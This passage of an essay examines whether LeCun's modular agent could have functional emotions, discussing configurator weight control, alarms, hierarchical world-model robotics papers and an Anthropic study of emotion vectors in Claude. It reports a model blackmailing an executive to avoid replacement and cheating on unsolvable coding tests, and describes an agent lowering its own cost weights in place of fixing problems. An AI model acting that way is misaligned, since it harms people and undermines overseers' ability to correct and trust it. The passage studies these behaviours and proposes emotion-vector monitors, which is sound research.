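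LeCun compares the configurator to the parts of the prefrontal cortex that exercise executive control, and suggests that it may need to be able to monitor itself. That makes it the counterpart of Sloman's self-monitoring layer, so an equivalent of grief or infatuation would require it to lose control sometimes. A designer would normally treat that as a fault and try to remove it.

This objection is weakest for Sloman's primary emotions, which leave a person almost no time to lose control of her deliberation. An alarm that changed every module's settings, including the configurator's, would be close to a primary emotion even if the configurator later approved of all the changes.

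### Who controls the weights

If the configurator can lower the electrical weight to zero, the robot will shelve books in any depth of water whenever the configurator gives the books priority, so the cost has no control precedence. If the configurator can't change the weight at all, the third step of the alarm is impossible.

LeCun restricts changes to the intrinsic cost to stop the agent from drifting into bad behaviour. If an agent that acts to keep its cost low can also change how that cost is calculated, the easiest way for it to deal with a flat battery is to lower the cost assigned to a flat battery instead of recharging.

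The same danger applies to the weights if the configurator's training rewards it for a low weighted cost. When every term IC_i(s) is zero or more,

$$\min_{u_i \ge 0}\ \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) = 0 \quad \text{in every state } s$$

because setting every weight to zero makes the whole sum vanish. If some terms are negative, as LeCun allows for pleasure, the configurator would turn those up as far as it could. It would be perfectly content in a flood. A designer can avoid this by training the configurator on the raw scores, which the weights don't affect.

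A designer could also set limits on every weight. If all the weights must stay between 0.5 and 2, the ratio of any two can vary from 0.25 to 4, a sixteenfold change in their relative importance. This range is useful, but the limits prevent the configurator from making the robot ignore everything except the water, as a terrified person might.

A better solution may be to let the alarm control the lower limit for a time. Suppose the weight on electrical danger can never be less than

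$$u_{\min}(t) = 0.1 + 1.9\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

where t is the time since the last alarm and τ controls how fast the limit falls. When the alarm goes off, the limit rises to 2. If τ is 10 minutes, it takes nearly 16 minutes to fall to 0.5, the weight below which the robot would go back to a basement that is still wet. Until then, the configurator can plan around the danger but can't decide that it no longer matters.

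This would give the cost a modest form of control precedence, but it would also make the robot less flexible. If its owner needed it to go back and rescue a rare manuscript, the configurator couldn't lower the weight in time. People have the same trouble with their fears. To avoid it, a designer might reasonably leave control precedence out of the robot, even if it is essential to fear.

### One engine

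LeCun's agent has only one world model engine, so it has the shortage that Simon and Sloman thought made interruption useful. A robot using that engine to plan how to shelve 200 books can't also use it to plan an escape from the basement, so something has to switch the engine to the escape.

The shortage creates a need for interrupts but doesn't supply them. A robot without interrupts would finish its plan for the books while the water rose. The shortage alone therefore can't justify the word "inevitably."

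The robot's designer also chooses whether it has this shortage. LeCun speculates that a brain large enough to hold many independent world models, each with a fixed purpose, might not need a configurator. The designer could add a second, smaller world model that only looked for danger and planned ways out of it. The robot would then have an escape plan ready whenever it needed one, and wouldn't have to stop thinking about the books to make it.

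Even so, the robot has only one body. If one engine recommends reaching for a shelf and the other recommends running for the stairs, the robot can't do both. Something must still decide which plan to carry out and be able to stop a movement that has already begun. Extra engines would therefore reduce the need to interrupt thought much more than the need to interrupt action.

### An emotion spread over several modules

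The best reply on LeCun's behalf accepts most of these points. It identifies the robot's fear with the whole process, in which the electrical score rises, a trigger goes off, and the agent's weights, subgoal, perception and planning all change and stay changed for a time. So no single module is afraid, which is consistent with Sloman's view that emotions need no module of their own.

Under this reply, the cost module also has a role. Only a rise in its score would set off the alarm. Its evaluation would also help to distinguish fear from elation, while the configurator's choice of subgoal would help to distinguish fear from anger.

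Accepting this reply means dropping the claim that having a cost module is enough. Three versions of the robot could have the same cost module and give the flood the same score, but differ in the connections between modules. In the first, the electrical score changes only the choice of plan. In the second, it also sets off a trigger that stops the robot. In the third, the trigger also makes the configurator carry out the other seven steps. Only the third has something that Frijda or Sloman would clearly recognise as the functional counterpart of fear.

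So LeCun may well be right that an agent built from his six modules could have the equivalent of emotions. Whether it did would depend on how the modules are connected, which his paper leaves to the designer or to training.

### What researchers have built

By October 2026, researchers had built several parts of a configurator, mostly for perception and subgoals. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites LeCun's configurator as the idea behind its system, ConfigWM. A short text description of the task determines how ConfigWM turns an image into a state, so the same image can produce different states for different tasks.

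To train the encoder, the researchers took scenes from three simulated environments and added up to eight moving objects that looked like the real target. In one environment, a robot has to push a T-shaped block into place, and the distractors are T-shaped blocks in other colours. The encoder receives the crowded scene and the task description, and learns to produce a representation that matches the scene without the distractors. A world model then learns to predict how these representations change with the robot's actions, and the robot plans with it much as V-JEPA 2-AC does.

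With eight distractors, ConfigWM kept on average 83.8 per cent of the success rate it had with none, while the systems Shen and colleagues compared it with kept only 42 per cent. Training those systems on crowded scenes didn't reliably help. This is good evidence that configuring perception for a task improves planning when many irrelevant things are in view.

But the robot learns to ignore whatever its task description doesn't mention. If one of the distractors were a snake, the encoder might filter it out before it reached any cost module, just as priming for tools hid the live cable in the drawer. An alarm could also use this mechanism, by changing the description from "find the red block" to "find the way out". ConfigWM has no such alarm, and its signal comes from whoever writes the description.

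Progress on subgoals has been faster. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from Meta, New York University and other institutions, describes a robot that plans with two world models, one predicting over longer stretches of time than the other. If z₁ represents what the robot sees now and z_g represents a picture of the goal, the upper level finds the large-scale actions l that bring it closest to the goal. The first state it predicts on the way, z̃₁, becomes the subgoal for the lower level, which finds small movements a that reach it:

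$$l^* = \arg\min_l \lVert z_g - F_2(l; z_1) \rVert_1, \qquad \tilde z_1 = F_2(l_1^*; z_1), \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a \lVert \tilde z_1 - F_1(a; z_1) \rVert_1$$

F₂ is the slow world model and F₁ is the fast one. The method helps when the robot has to move away from the goal before it can reach it, for example to fetch a cup it has to put somewhere else. On a real robot arm, the method moved a cup to the right place in 70 per cent of trials and a box in 60 per cent. The same low-level planner without an upper level never succeeded at either.

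This answers part of the question that LeCun left open, because the agent finds its own subgoals by searching for them. On the robot arm, both levels also replan at every step, so the subgoal can change as soon as the world does. But the goal z_g stays the same throughout, so these equations let the robot revise how it moves the cup but not where it is trying to put it. An interrupt in Simon's sense would have to replace z_g.

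*Mind the Gap* (2026) adds an upper level of this kind to an existing world model without retraining the lower one. In *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026), the robot makes a new upper-level plan only after it has worked through every subgoal in the old one. With four subgoals up to 25 steps apart, it may go about 100 steps without reconsidering them, which makes it a bold agent in Kinny and Georgeff's sense.

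Xiang and Liu (2026), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, replaced the upper level's search with a small trained network. The network uses the current state and the goal to steer the existing upper-level predictor towards a suitable subgoal, which it learned to do from recordings of past behaviour. It raised the average success rate by 19 to 36 percentage points over the search on three simulated benchmarks and matched the search on a fourth. It also cut the time needed to choose a subgoal more than a hundredfold. This is similar to LeCun's idea that agents should turn slow planning into quick habits, but applied to the choice of subgoals. An agent that could choose a new subgoal this quickly would be well equipped to respond to an alarm, but the network's only inputs are the state and the goal, so it doesn't receive the score that would signal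 a problem.

According to their papers, the robot in each of these systems pursues the goal someone gave it until it succeeds or runs out of time. The systems show that a designer could now build several of the alarm's steps, but none connects those steps to anything like an intrinsic cost.

### Emotion representations in a language model

Large language models work without a cost module of LeCun's kind. A chatbot writes a reply one piece of text at a time, and no separate module scores the states of the world that the reply might lead to. If such a model still has states that change its behaviour as emotions do, then those effects can arise without a cost module.

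Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such states in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories about it and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They call the resulting direction in the model's internal activity an emotion vector.

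The vectors respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller and feeling great, the vector for "terrified" was more active if the dose was 8,000 milligrams than if it was 1,000, with the rest of the message unchanged. The vectors differ mainly along two dimensions, which roughly match pleasantness and arousal.

The researchers then steered the model, which means they added a vector to its activity to change its behaviour. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22 per cent of trials without steering, in 72 per cent with a little of the "desperate" vector added, and in none with the same amount of "calm". In seven programming tasks that had no honest solution, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when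 strongly steered away from "desperate" and about 70 per cent when strongly steered towards it.

These results are hard to explain by pleasantness alone, because both "happy" and "sad" made blackmail less likely. Strong anger made the model email the whole company about the affair and so lose its only leverage. Sofroniew and colleagues think the anger had disrupted the model's planning. One vector can also affect different activities, including writing code, threatening an executive and answering a user, as one would expect of a mode that changes the whole system.

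The resemblance is weaker in duration. Oatley and Johnson-Laird's modes keep a system in one state for a time, but the emotion vectors mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers looked for a more lasting state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or talked about something else. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 per cent by chance. However, the ordinary documents that activated it most strongly had little emotional content, so the researchers doubted that it had found a general state.

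Their steering experiments don't settle this, because the researchers sustained the state themselves by adding the vector throughout each test. The experiments show only what a lasting mode of desperation would do to the model. Without steering, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model failed one programming test after another, and less active once it had found a way to cheat. This looks like a lasting state, but the model can look back at its earlier text at every step, so it may be producing the state afresh each time, like someone with no memory who gets upset again whenever he reads his diary. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that persistence may be the wrong thing to require of this kind of system. A functional control theorist could agree, if the repeated state kept affecting behaviour and resisted other demands as a lasting one would.

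The vectors aren't specific to the assistant either. The same ones are active for the emotions of the user and of characters in stories, and the researchers found no separate set for the model's own part in a conversation. Evaluative theorists who hold that an emotion must concern one's own interests will see this as a serious weakness, which LeCun's intrinsic cost doesn't have.

None of this contradicts LeCun's 2022 claim that a cost module is enough for the equivalent of emotions, because he did not claim that one is necessary. It does suggest that the control a configurator would have to provide can arise without a cost module. In this case, it probably arose because the model learned from human writing how frightened, angry and desperate people behave. LeCun's agent would have a score for danger, but perhaps nothing that changed the rest of the system in response. Claude seems to have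 some of those changes even without such a score.

Sofroniew and colleagues propose using the vectors as monitors while a model is in use. If the desperation or anger vector became very active, the monitor could trigger closer checks on the model's output, pass the conversation to a person, or calm the model's internal state. Such a monitor would run alongside the model, respond to signs of trouble without being called by the model, and change how the model worked from then on. This is very close to the alarm that LeCun's configurator lacks, except that it would respond to something like an emotion and try to stop it.
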